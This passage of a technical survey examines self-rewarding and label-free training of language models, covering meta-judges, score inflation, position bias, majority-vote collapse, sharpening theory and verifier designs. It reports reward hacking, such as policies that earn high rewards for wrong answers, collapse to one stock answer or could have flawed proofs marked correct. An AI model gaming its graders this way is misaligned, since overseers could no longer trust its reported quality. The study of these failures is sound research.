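Wu and colleagues tested the judge in three ways. First, the seed model wrote two answers to each prompt and GPT-4 picked the better one. They kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 made the same choice in both orders. Second, each judge picked the best and worst of seven seed-model answers, and they checked whether GPT-4 agreed. Third, they compared the judge with human rankings of 580 answers to 190 prompts from Open Assistant. A tie counts as half an agreement.

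| Agreement (%) | Seed model | After judging examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's pairs, self-rewarding | 56.0 | 51.5 | 56.5 | 52.7 | 55.7 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4's pairs, meta-rewarding | 56.0 | 51.5 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Judge's own pairs, self-rewarding | 55.8 | 61.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| Judge's own pairs, meta-rewarding | 55.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
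| Human rankings, self-rewarding | 62.8 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| Human rankings, meta-rewarding | 62.8 | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

On GPT-4's pairs, the meta-rewarding judge's score rose, fell, rose again and fell again. It finished 1.5 points above the seed model's, a difference of two or three pairs out of 170, and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On the judge's own pairs, the score rose more steadily, and judge training gave a clear lead in the first two rounds. By round 4 the untrained judge had caught up, with the two scoring 64.4% and 64.5%. Each judge also chose the pairs it was tested on here, so a rising score may partly mean that the pairs became easier to tell apart.

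The judge's agreement with people dropped to 57.7% after the first round of meta-rewarding, rose to 66.6% after the second and then fell back to 63.0%, almost exactly where it had started. The preprint, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), states that the improvement "is not sustained over later training iterations" and suggests that the model's own answers had moved away from the human-written ones in the test. It also names limited improvement on answers the model didn't write as a limitation of the method. The version that Wu and colleagues published in 2025 has the same table but neither statement.

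The self-rewarding runs are a fairly direct test of Yuan and colleagues' idea that a model gets better at judging as it gets better at following instructions, because the model trained only on answers. The results support the idea weakly at best. Agreement with GPT-4 on the judge's own pairs rose, agreement on GPT-4's pairs fluctuated without a trend, and agreement with people ended slightly lower.

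### A meta-judge that favours high scores

The clearest finding in the experiment is that the meta-judge's preference for higher scores grew between the first and second rounds. When two judgements of the same answer gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one that gave the higher score 63.04% of the time in the first round and 97.68% in the second, after the model had trained on judgement pairs once.

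Some preference for the higher score could be legitimate. If a judge tends to underrate answers, the more generous of two judgements will usually be more accurate. But for a 97.68% preference to be legitimate, the stricter judgement would have to be wrong almost every time on the answers where the judge disagreed with itself most.

Position bias grew as well. The figures are the share of comparisons won by the judgement in first place.

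| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both judgements give the same score | 47.79% | 87.75% |
| The judgements give different scores | 41.12% | 56.18% |
| All comparisons | 43.92% | 68.11% |

Together, the two biases come close to a simple rule for the second round: pick the judgement with the higher score, and if the scores are equal, pick the one that comes first. Swapping the order cancels most of the preference for the first position, but the preference for higher scores remains in the ratings. The top-rated judgement of an answer will therefore nearly always have given it a high score, and the bottom-rated one a low score. A pair of judgements chosen this way contains little information beyond "score this higher", and DPO trains the model to write judgements that give high scores.

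The judge's average score rose accordingly, from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. To measure this, Wu and colleagues had the *seed model* write seven answers to each validation prompt, and had successive judges score those answers eleven times. Many of the new scores were 4.5, 4.75 or 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points.

Using the seed model's answers throughout is what makes this a test of judge drift. In an ordinary training log, the average score depends on the judge and on the answers, and both change every round. Write S(J, A) for the average score that judge J gives to answers from model A. The change between the start and round t splits into two parts:

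S(J_t, A_t) − S(J_0, A_0) = [ S(J_t, A_0) − S(J_0, A_0) ] + [ S(J_t, A_t) − S(J_t, A_0) ]

The first bracket measures drift because only the judge changes, while the second measures the effect of changing the answers under a fixed judge. Wu and colleagues measured the first bracket and found a rise of at least 0.6 points, when the scale had only 0.9 points left above 4.1. That rise would have appeared in a log of training scores even if the answers had never improved.

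The test can't show which judge was more accurate, because there are no correct scores to compare against. DPO uses only the order of the answers, so a higher average isn't harmful in itself. But when most answers score close to the maximum of 5, the judge separates them less well, which Wu and colleagues list among the method's limitations. They see some benefit in the scores of 4.75 and 4.9, which allow finer distinctions near the top than whole points would.

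Other papers also separate changes in the judge from changes in what is judged by keeping the latter fixed. *Who Drifted* (2026) deliberately creates judge drift by rescoring the same items with a smaller model, or with the same model under a harsher prompt. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies human voters who compare chatbots and can vote that both answers are bad. Of 18 models that had not changed, 17 drew significantly more of these votes over time, with an average rise of 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend for pairs of other unchanged models cut the average rise to 0.19 points. A self-rewarding run could make the same correction by scoring a fixed set of old answers every round. This would remove a shift common to all answers, but not a change in which answers the judge prefers.

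### Later attempts to correct the meta-judge

One remedy is to use a different model as the meta-judge. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, using JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding where the correct choice is known. A small Llama 3.1 model, the same size as Wu and colleagues', picked the correct answer 50.29% of the time, about what guessing would give. When the same model also acted as meta-judge and filtered its own judgements, 51.76% of those it kept were correct. When GPT-4o did the filtering, 67.77% of those it kept were correct.

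Self-filtering helped a stronger judge, GPT-4o-mini, more, raising the share from 61.71% to 68.89%. Using several models together as meta-judges brought it to about 77%. These figures cover only the judgements that survive the filter, so they don't show how many good ones were thrown away. Still, they suggest that a weak model, like the one Wu and colleagues used, has little to gain from reviewing its own verdicts.

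The cause doesn't seem to be that models favor verdicts they know are their own, at least for stronger models. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed earlier verdicts for seven kinds of bias. In some runs it was told that a verdict was its own, and in others that a different model had produced it. Its accuracy after the review differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between the two conditions. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the field, offers a likelier explanation, which is that language models have similar biases, so a stack of them mostly checks for internal consistency and not for truth. A meta-judge that shares every weight with the judge would be the extreme case.

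Researchers have studied position bias most directly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that it is strongest when two candidates are close in quality, which fits the jump to 87.75% for judgements with equal scores. Ordinary training can also increase it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed the OLMo-2 and Zephyr model families through their training stages and found that the trained judges were more swayed by length and position.

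Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether meta-judging reduces such biases. They changed something irrelevant in the prompt, such as the order of the answers or the length of one of them, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. A meta-judge that selected the best of several judgements was about as biased as a single judge, but one that read the judgements and wrote its own was noticeably less biased. Wu and colleagues' meta-judge only selects, so this result favours a different design from theirs. But Ma and colleagues did not train any models on the results, and a bias that looks modest in a single test can grow over several rounds of training.

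Another approach is to reward the judge for consistency as well as correctness. The reward-modelling survey describes a 2025 method by Whitehouse and colleagues that gives a judge extra reward when its verdict stays the same after the answers swap places. The method still needs questions with known answers to reward correctness. Silva and colleagues summarise a 2024 method by Trivedi and colleagues, in which a model writes several judgements of the same answer. Trivedi and colleagues tried picking the better judgements by a known correct score, by a meta-judge, or by the most common score. Pairs with a wide gap between the better and worse judgement gave the best results.

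A meta-judge can also correct for generous scoring. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark of travel-planning tasks, added one because its first judge sometimes missed invented facts and scored too kindly. This meta-judge can lower a score but not raise it. It penalised 50 of 1,500 conversations generated by GPT-5.1, and when the researchers inspected those 50 by hand, they found real errors that the first judge had missed. They take the low number as a sign that the first judge was reliable. But they don't report checking the other 1,450, so both models could equally have missed the same errors.

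*When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) avoids inflation by not training the judge. The researchers copy the policy at the start of training, freeze the copy and use it as the judge. Its score only adjusts a separate reward within fixed limits. When they used the raw score as the reward, the policy converged too early on whatever the copy scored highly.

*DUAL RM* (2026) replaces the model's opinion of its judgements with a measure of their effect on answers. One reward model lists criteria for a good answer and revises the answer to meet them. A second reward model measures how much each revision improved the answer, and the first is rewarded for that improvement, so a generous judgement gets no reward unless it leads to a better answer. The weak point is now the second model, which has to recognise improvements.

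## Rewards taken from the model's own agreement and confidence

A model can grade itself without writing judgements. If it solves the same maths problem 32 times, a short program can reward each solution by how often its final answer comes up, or by how much probability the model gave its own words. This removes the risk of a misapplied rubric or a meta-judge biased towards high scores. But the reward now depends only on the policy's current outputs, so the grader changes with every weight update, whereas in Yuan and colleagues' loop it changed only between rounds.

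### Majority voting

Researchers tested the counting version in 2025 under the name Self-Rewarded Training, which is easy to confuse with self-rewarding language models. It works on problems whose final answers a program can compare. For each problem:

1. The policy writes n solutions, each ending in a final answer.
2. The most common final answer becomes the provisional correct answer.
3. Every solution that ends in it earns 1, and every other solution earns 0.
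4. A policy-gradient update uses those rewards.

In symbols, with ans(y) for the final answer of solution y:

m(x) = the answer a that maximises Σᵢ [ ans(yᵢ) = a ]

r(x, yᵢ) = [ ans(yᵢ) = m(x) ]

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, as in the battle matrix. This is ordinary training with an answer key, except that the vote replaces the key.

Suppose the policy writes 20 solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 42. Nine reach the answer 36 and eight reach 42. The training update weights each solution by its reward minus the average reward of the 20.

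| Final answer | Solutions | Push with an answer key | Push with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (wrong) | 9 | −0.40 | +0.55 |
| 42 (correct) | 8 | +0.60 | −0.45 |
| Others (wrong) | 3 | −0.40 | −0.45 |

Training on the vote makes the policy produce 36 more often and the correct answer less often, when it should do the opposite. This makes 36 more likely to win the next vote.

A small sample doesn't always pick the policy's most likely answer. Suppose the policy gives one wrong answer with probability 45% and the right answer with probability 40%, with the rest scattered among other answers. In a vote among eight solutions, the wrong answer wins outright about 48% of the time and the right answer about 36%. With 32 solutions, the figures are about 58% and 34%. Over many updates, the most likely answer still gains probability, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that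 a majority-vote reward drives that probability towards 1. This helps on problems where the most likely answer is right and does harm on the others.

Self-Rewarded Training used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised model with 7 billion parameters, and 32 solutions per problem. Early in training, the model did about as well on unseen competition problems as a copy trained with the correct answers. At first, the vote used to grade the solutions also became more accurate as the model improved. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The model had started to write random tokens followed by one fixed answer, such as "the solution is 1", whatever the question was. These answers earned high rewards because they agreed with one another.

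It is a little surprising that a grader with so many errors could match an answer key. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch, the group of problems used for a single update, have a component in common. Errors that push the weights in unrelated directions mostly cancel when the update averages over many problems, while errors that push the same way add up. This could explain both halves of the DAPO run. Early mistakes on different problems may have little to do with each other, but once the model begins giving the same answer to many problems, the wrong votes all reinforce that habit. The paper still describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

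### Why the same answer to every question earns full marks

With enough solutions per problem, the expected reward is roughly the probability of the policy's most common answer. Any policy that always gives the same answer to a given problem gets the maximum reward of 1, even if the answer is wrong. A model that answers "1" to everything therefore gets the same reward as a model that solves every problem correctly, whereas grading against an answer key would give the maximum only to the correct model.

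The objective therefore has an enormous number of solutions that score as well as the correct one, and training tends to find whichever is easiest to reach. Always replying "1" requires no mathematics and works on problems the model has never seen, whereas solving every problem consistently requires the model to keep reasoning well.

Once a model has settled on a stock answer, training also tends to keep it there. Suppose that 31 of 32 solutions say "1" and one gives the correct answer. The 31 matching solutions each get a reward of 1 and the correct one gets 0, so the average is 31/32. Subtracting that average leaves the correct solution with −0.97 and each of the others with +0.03, so the update makes the correct solution less likely. When all 32 agree, every reward equals the average and the weights stop changing.

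In a follow-up, the researchers trained and tested the model on the same 30 problems from AIME 2024. As expected from the argument, the model came to give the same answer each time it attempted a given problem, for nearly every problem. But its accuracy stayed high, and it never adopted a single answer for all the problems. The researchers suggest that the updates fade once the model agrees with itself on a small set, while a large set keeps supplying new problems on which a shortcut would earn reward. The gain was also limited, since a majority vote over the untrained model's answers did almost as well.

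They also found three ways to avoid the collapse on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy on every test set peaked at about the same point, so a labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough to show when to stop.
- **Voting in advance.** The original model voted once on every problem, and training used those stored answers. The run was stable and ended with similar performance.
- **Training on easier problems.** On the easiest third of DAPO, the model kept improving over three passes through the data. It reached about the level of a model trained on the whole set with correct answers.

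Voting in advance amounts to using a frozen judge. It worked, and updating the vote during training made the run less stable while adding little accuracy. This is some evidence against the idea that a grader should improve along with the policy. Training on easier problems probably worked because the majority is usually right on them. Researchers can select these problems without labels by keeping those on which the model's answers already agree most.

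Other experiments suggest that the collapse isn't limited to one model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward spiked under majority voting on science questions, and its performance then fell. On maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's performance fell while its training reward rose. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable over a long run. Perhaps its maths training made the majority answer right often enough, but such training doesn't always prevent collapse, since the larger Qwen maths model collapsed on DAPO.

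### Confidence as a reward

A vote needs answers that a program can compare. A reward based on confidence doesn't, because it uses the probabilities the model assigns as it writes. One version, *self-certainty*, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with a uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same chance:

self-certainty(y) = average over tokens i of KL( U ‖ pᵢ )

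U is the uniform distribution and pᵢ is the model's distribution at token i. The value is near zero when the model's predictions are almost uniform and grows as they become more uneven. Other versions reward low entropy (a measure of how spread out the predictions are) or the probability the model assigns to the text.

These rewards indicate whether an answer is right only to the extent that the model's confidence is already linked to its accuracy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that the entropy and probability rewards behave much like majority voting. With 16 or more solutions per problem, training converged faster but also collapsed sooner. For voting, this fits the arithmetic above, since a larger sample more reliably picks the policy's current most likely answer.

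Results on self-certainty conflict. In the same experiments it stayed stable at every sample size but barely improved the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports a complete collapse for Qwen2.5-1.5B on science questions, and another after about 200 updates for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the one model on which voting was stable. Differences in setup may explain the conflict, but self-certainty isn't reliably safe from collapse.

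### What happens when the reward is the model's own probability

Likelihood rewards are simple enough to work out exactly. In the theory of Fu and colleagues, the reward is log π(y|x) and the current model is also the reference model. Putting both into the exact solution for DPO gives:

π_new(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp( log π(y|x) / β ) = π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

Here β is the penalty weight from the earlier formulas. (Fu and colleagues write the weight as 1/β in their statement of the objective, which would make the exponent 1 + β. Their loss function gives the version above, and the two agree at β = 1.)

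At β = 1, each round squares every answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the new probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
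| Answer B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Answer C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| κ | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

This process is called *sharpening*. It changes the gaps between the answers' probabilities but never their order. The last row shows κ, Fu and colleagues' measure of how far a model is from being sure of its top answer, which falls steadily towards its ideal value of 1. If B is the correct answer, κ falls in the same way even though the chance of a correct reply drops from 30% to 2%.

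Voting and likelihood can favour different answers, because a vote pools all the solutions that reach the same result. For example, a model might have one wrong stock solution with probability 20% and 40 differently worded correct solutions with probability 2% each. The correct answer wins the vote by 80% to 20%. If one round of rewarding likelihood squares each solution's probability, the stock solution gets 0.04 and the correct ones get 40 × 0.0004 = 0.016 combined. After rescaling, the wrong answer has a probability of about 71%.

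### What the theorem guarantees

Fu and colleagues count a round as a failure on a prompt if the model gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less. The threshold comes from *greedy decoding*, in which a model always writes the most likely next word. If an answer has more than half of the probability, so does every opening part of it, so greedy decoding will find it. Otherwise it may not. For example, the most likely answer might begin with "The" while several less likely answers begin with "So" and together have more probability. The model would then write "So" and miss the most likely answer.

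They prove that one round can't be relied on. In the hardest cases, the share of prompts on which it fails is at least about

√( κ₀ · log|Π| / n )

where κ₀ is the starting value of κ, |Π| is the number of models the training could produce, and n is the number of training examples. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over 4,000 answers has κ₀ of about 4,000. With 4,000 examples, the bound doesn't shrink to anything useful, however clever the algorithm. Further rounds wear away the influence of κ₀, and the remaining error falls roughly as 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it.

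The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The reward is exactly the log-probability.
- The ideal model for the objective is among those the training can produce.
- In every round, the top answer to every prompt keeps at least a minimum probability and leads the runner-up by at least a minimum margin.
- Every answer has the same length.

The last assumption matters because the log-probability of a text is a sum with one term per token, and no term is positive, so every extra token tends to lower the reward. If answers differed in length, a likelihood reward would favour short ones regardless of quality.

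This proof doesn't cover a model that scores answers with a written rubric, because the score it writes after reading an answer needn't follow the answer's probability. If a judge gave answers A, B and C scores of 3, 5 and 4, the same formula at β = 1 would turn their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into about 0.15, 0.68 and 0.17. B would overtake A, which can't happen when the reward is the model's own probability. A rubric can therefore make the policy's preferences better or worse.

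In the theory of likelihood rewards, the next round's grader is known exactly because it is the new policy's probabilities. With a rubric, the scores come from the same updated weights under a different prompt, and no equation relates them to the policy's new preferences. The proof that κ shrinks each round needs such an equation, so it doesn't cover rubric scores. Fu and colleagues defend their choice of reward by citing a 2025 result in which raw log-probabilities outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. That is a good reason to study likelihood rewards, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to the rubric-based self-rewarding that Yuan and colleagues tested.

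### Measuring the self-confirming loop

Several teams have tried to weaken the loop while keeping rewards label-free. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) first separates three things that can go wrong with a reward: noise, coupling and skew. Measuring noise and skew requires the correct answers, so those two measures are used for diagnosis and not as rewards.

**Noise** is the average gap between the reward rᵢ that a solution received and the reward r*ᵢ that an answer key would have given it:

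ρ_noise = average of | rᵢ − r*ᵢ |

In the example with 36 and 42, majority voting gives the wrong reward to the nine solutions ending in 36 and the eight ending in 42, so its noise is 17/20, or 0.85. A softer rule that rewards each solution with the share of solutions that agree with it gives 0.45 to the wrong answer and 0.40 to the right one. If the other three solutions all have different answers, the softer rule's noise is 0.45. But when the majority answer is right, majority voting has no noise and the softer rule still has some.

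**Coupling** measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own opinion:

ρ_selfbias = 1 − average of | rᵢ − r̃ᵢ |

Here r̃ᵢ is the reward the solution would get from its own policy alone. Majority voting with one policy scores 1 by definition.

**Skew** compares the reward withheld from correct solutions with the reward given to wrong ones. Tan and colleagues divide the first total by the second, then subtract the ratio expected if errors were unrelated to correctness, which is the accuracy divided by one minus the accuracy. If half of a model's solutions are right, the expected ratio is 1. A reward that withholds 40 points from correct solutions for every 45 it gives to wrong ones then has a ratio of 0.89 and a skew of −0.11. A negative skew indicates over-rewarding.

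To see which of these causes the damage, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 arithmetic problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. More noise slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy, and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, because it reinforces mistakes, while withholding a reward only weakens the reinforcement of correct answers. Coupling amplified whatever was already happening, so it helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

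### Mixing in a second opinion

Tan and colleagues' method, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), trains two policies at once and pools their solutions. Suppose the first policy gives 36 in 45% of its solutions and 42, the correct answer, in 40%, while the second gives 36 in 20% and 42 in 55%. In the pool, 36 has a 32.5% share and 42 has 47.5%, so the correct answer is now the most common.

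The reward is a blend of two rules:

r = (1 − α) · (pooled share of the answer) + α · [ the answer won the vote ]

The weight α is the two policies' confidence in the winning answer, which *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* computes from the vote shares and token probabilities. If α were just the winning share, 0.475, the answer 42 would earn about 0.72 and 36 about 0.17. The rule approaches a plain vote when the policies agree strongly, and minority answers keep some credit when they don't. RLER also uses fewer of the winning solutions for the update when confidence is low, which limits the damage from a wrong winner. After training, the researchers merge the two policies' weights into one model.

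On DAPO, RLER kept its coupling close to 1 where the majority was right and reduced it where the majority was wrong. This is desirable if two models tend to agree on correct answers and make different mistakes. But neither policy is ever given a correct answer, so a mistake that both share would still win the vote.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) offers three variants. The first compares the model's answers across differently worded versions of the same question, the second takes provisional answers from a separate "teacher" model that the researchers keep updating during the run, and the third combines the two. Rewording a question can expose an answer that depends on incidental phrasing, but it wouldn't by itself rule out replying "1" to everything, since that reply is the same for every wording. The teacher should help more with this problem, because a policy that suddenly switched to a stock answer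 would earn little reward for as long as the teacher continued to give varied ones.

*RESTRAIN* uses a single policy and penalises solutions that look overconfident and problems on which the answers agree too little. It reports a rise of up to 140.7% in small models' first-attempt accuracy on competition problems. This rise must be relative because it exceeds 100%, and the starting accuracy on very hard problems is usually low.

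Tan and colleagues compared most of these approaches by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and testing it on six maths benchmarks. *Average accuracy* below is the mean over eight attempts at each problem. *Solved at least once* counts the problems that at least one of the eight attempts got right. The INTUITOR method uses self-certainty.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
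|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Language model as judge | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of solutions that agree | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority voting | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| INTUITOR | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Training with the judge halved the model's accuracy. Counting answers was a much safer signal than written verdicts, at least for maths problems with checkable answers.

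RLER's reported 6.2% gain over Co-rewarding is relative, and the absolute gain is 2.2 percentage points. Nearly nine tenths of that gain comes from two small competition sets, AMC 2023 and AMC 2024. On the other four benchmarks, RLER was three points ahead on MATH500, about level on the two AIME sets, and behind on HMMT. Its 4.5-point lead over plain majority voting is more convincing.

Most of the label-free methods raised the model's average accuracy, but all of them made it less likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts. Training with correct answers raised both measures. Sharpening would produce this pattern. When the model solved a problem only once in eight attempts before training, the correct answer was in the minority, and rewards based on the model's own agreement tend to remove minority answers.

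## Judges updated during training with outside evidence

Several teams update the judge during training, as the label-free methods do, but correct it with outside evidence such as answer keys, expert grades or human rankings. How well this works seems to depend on how closely the tasks that supply the evidence resemble the tasks the judge later scores.

### Correcting the judge with an answer key

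*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a maths policy and a separate reward model side by side, aiming to combine two graders that fail in opposite ways. Math-Verify is a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the answer key. When it marks a solution correct, it is right 96% of the time, but it recognises only 63% of correct solutions because it rejects answers in formats it can't read. A reward model handles varied formats better, but a policy can learn to fool it.

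To build their reward model, the researchers had 11 language models answer 5,917 maths problems, which produced 65,087 solutions. Math-Verify and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, each labelled every solution as right or wrong. The researchers kept the 58,738 solutions (about 90%) on which both agreed and used them to train VerifyRM, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier. It takes the problem, the reference answer and a solution, and returns a number between 0 and 1.

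VerifyRM judged 89.42% of solutions correctly on the maths part of VerifyBench, which tests graders that are given a reference answer. Math-Verify scored 79.93%, and ordinary reward models, which never see the reference answer, scored between 47% and 53%, about chance. Qwen3-4B, one of VerifyRM's labellers, scored 94.17%, so VerifyRM is a smaller but less accurate substitute for it.

Each step of Cooper then updates both models:

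1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem.
2. VerifyRM scores them, and a GRPO update trains the policy on the scores.
3. Math-Verify finds the solutions with correct answers, and the procedure picks one at random as the positive example.
4. An assistant model rewrites that solution into a wrong one of similar length, which becomes the negative example. If Math-Verify doesn't mark the rewrite wrong, the assistant tries again.
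5. VerifyRM trains on the pair. If there is no valid pair, the procedure skips this update for that problem.

The reward model's loss is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with q for the problem and a for the reference answer:

loss = −log σ( R(q, a, positive) − R(q, a, negative) )

Math-Verify is reliable for choosing positive examples, since nearly every solution it accepts is correct. It is less reliable for negative examples, because 204 of the 738 solutions it marked wrong in the VerifyBench test were correct. That is presumably why Cooper doesn't use the policy's own rejected solutions as negatives. Using Math-Verify to check the assistant's rewrites is safer, because the assistant is told to write a wrong solution and most of its attempts should already be wrong.

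The researchers trained two small models on 10,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(For the frozen reward model on Qwen, Hong and colleagues print an average of 38.91, which doesn't match the five scores beside it.)

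Training against the frozen judge made both policies much worse than no training. On one benchmark, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed around step 120 while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. The policy learned to get high rewards for wrong answers even though the judge's input included the correct answer to every problem.

Updating VerifyRM prevented this without making it more accurate overall. Its VerifyBench score stayed near 89.7% throughout, moving by less than half a point. The updates probably corrected errors on the solutions the policy was writing at the time. VerifyBench wouldn't detect these corrections because it is a fixed set of solutions, and a policy in training may write solutions quite unlike them.

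Updating the grader during the run also made training less stable with majority voting, but those updates relied on the policy's own answers, while these rely on reference answers. However, Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by only about half a point on each model, which could be due to chance. Both methods need a reference answer for every problem, so a developer who has those answers could use Math-Verify directly and lose little. The more important finding is that a judge needs continued correction if a team uses one.

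### A loop small enough to measure exactly

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the true quality of its policy can only be estimated. In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, a post on his personal site, Sarr (2026) avoids this problem with a toy version. The policy is a small neural network that writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight. Each of the 4,096 possible outputs has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge. The judge is another small network, which starts with a rough approximation of quality and then keeps training on the policy's outputs.

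Across five runs, true quality rose in the first iteration and then almost stopped rising, while the judge's scores kept going up. By the third iteration the policy was producing nearly the same output every time, so the judge was learning from a shrinking set of examples. Its ranking of all 4,096 outputs moved further from the true ranking.

Sarr then tried several remedies. *Agreement* below is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, where 1 means identical rankings.

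| Condition | Final quality | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge updated throughout | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge reset at intervals | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Judge updated once per 10 policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Slower updates plus correction with true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Continuous correction with true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

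Updating the judge more slowly was the most effective remedy that needed no outside evidence, and adding a small set of correctly labelled outputs helped a little more. Sarr calls adding these outputs a toy version of meta-rewarding, but Wu and colleagues' meta-judge had no access to true labels, so the result is better evidence for anchoring a judge with correctly labelled outputs than for meta-judging.

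The frozen judge and the slow, corrected judge finished with almost the same overall agreement (0.718 and 0.715), but the corrected judge led to much higher quality. As with Cooper, a judge's average accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how well it would train a policy.

The order of these gains is more reliable than their sizes. Sarr reports the best setting he found for each remedy, which makes them all look better, and one of the five baseline runs got stuck at a much lower quality, which lowered the baseline average. Averaging several judges removed that bad run without raising the best result, so perhaps half of the slower judge's gain also came from avoiding bad runs. The toy experiment has no language or prompts, and Sarr says it doesn't show how larger models would behave.

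### Experts' marks for mathematical proofs

Proofs can't be graded with an answer key, because the reasoning is the whole task, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses experts' marks instead. The team, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample of them. A proof earned 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall with minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw.

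The *verifier* is a language model that lists a proof's problems and then gives a mark. Its training reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its mark and s is the expert's. (The reward is zero if the output doesn't follow the required format.)

This reward lets a verifier earn full marks for giving the right score for the wrong reason. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because the third step skips a case. A verifier that gives 0.5 because of an imaginary error in the fifth step still earns full reward. The team therefore had experts mark the verifier's written analyses too, and trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those marks. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score reduces the reward for analyses that invent errors.

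On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so the increase could reflect better analyses or analyses better suited to the meta-verifier.

Next, the team trained a *generator* to write each proof together with a review of it, including a mark. Its reward is:

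R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here, s is the verifier's mark for the proof, s′ is the generator's own mark, and m is the meta-verification score for the review. The table shows what this rewards.

| Proof, as the verifier marks it | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, with a sound review | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with a sound review | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, with a sound review | 0.24 |
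| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator with a failed proof scores higher if its review reports the failure. If a proof could only pass or fail, and every review were sound, claiming success would raise its expected reward only when the proof had a better than even chance of passing. But the verifier decides whether a proof passes, so if it misses an error, the generator earns full marks for both the flawed proof and a review that calls it correct.

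This makes the verifier's accuracy on new proofs very important, and the team retrains it as the generator improves. Each iteration trains the verifier first and then starts the generator from the verifier's weights. The next verifier starts from a model that combines both skills. New proofs need new marks, and over time the team replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
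2. For every analysis that reports a problem, several meta-verifications vote on whether the problem is real.
3. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest mark survive the vote, the proof gets that mark.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof gets 1.
5. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

This procedure supplied all the marks in the last two iterations. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic marks matched expert judgement well when checked, but they give no figures.

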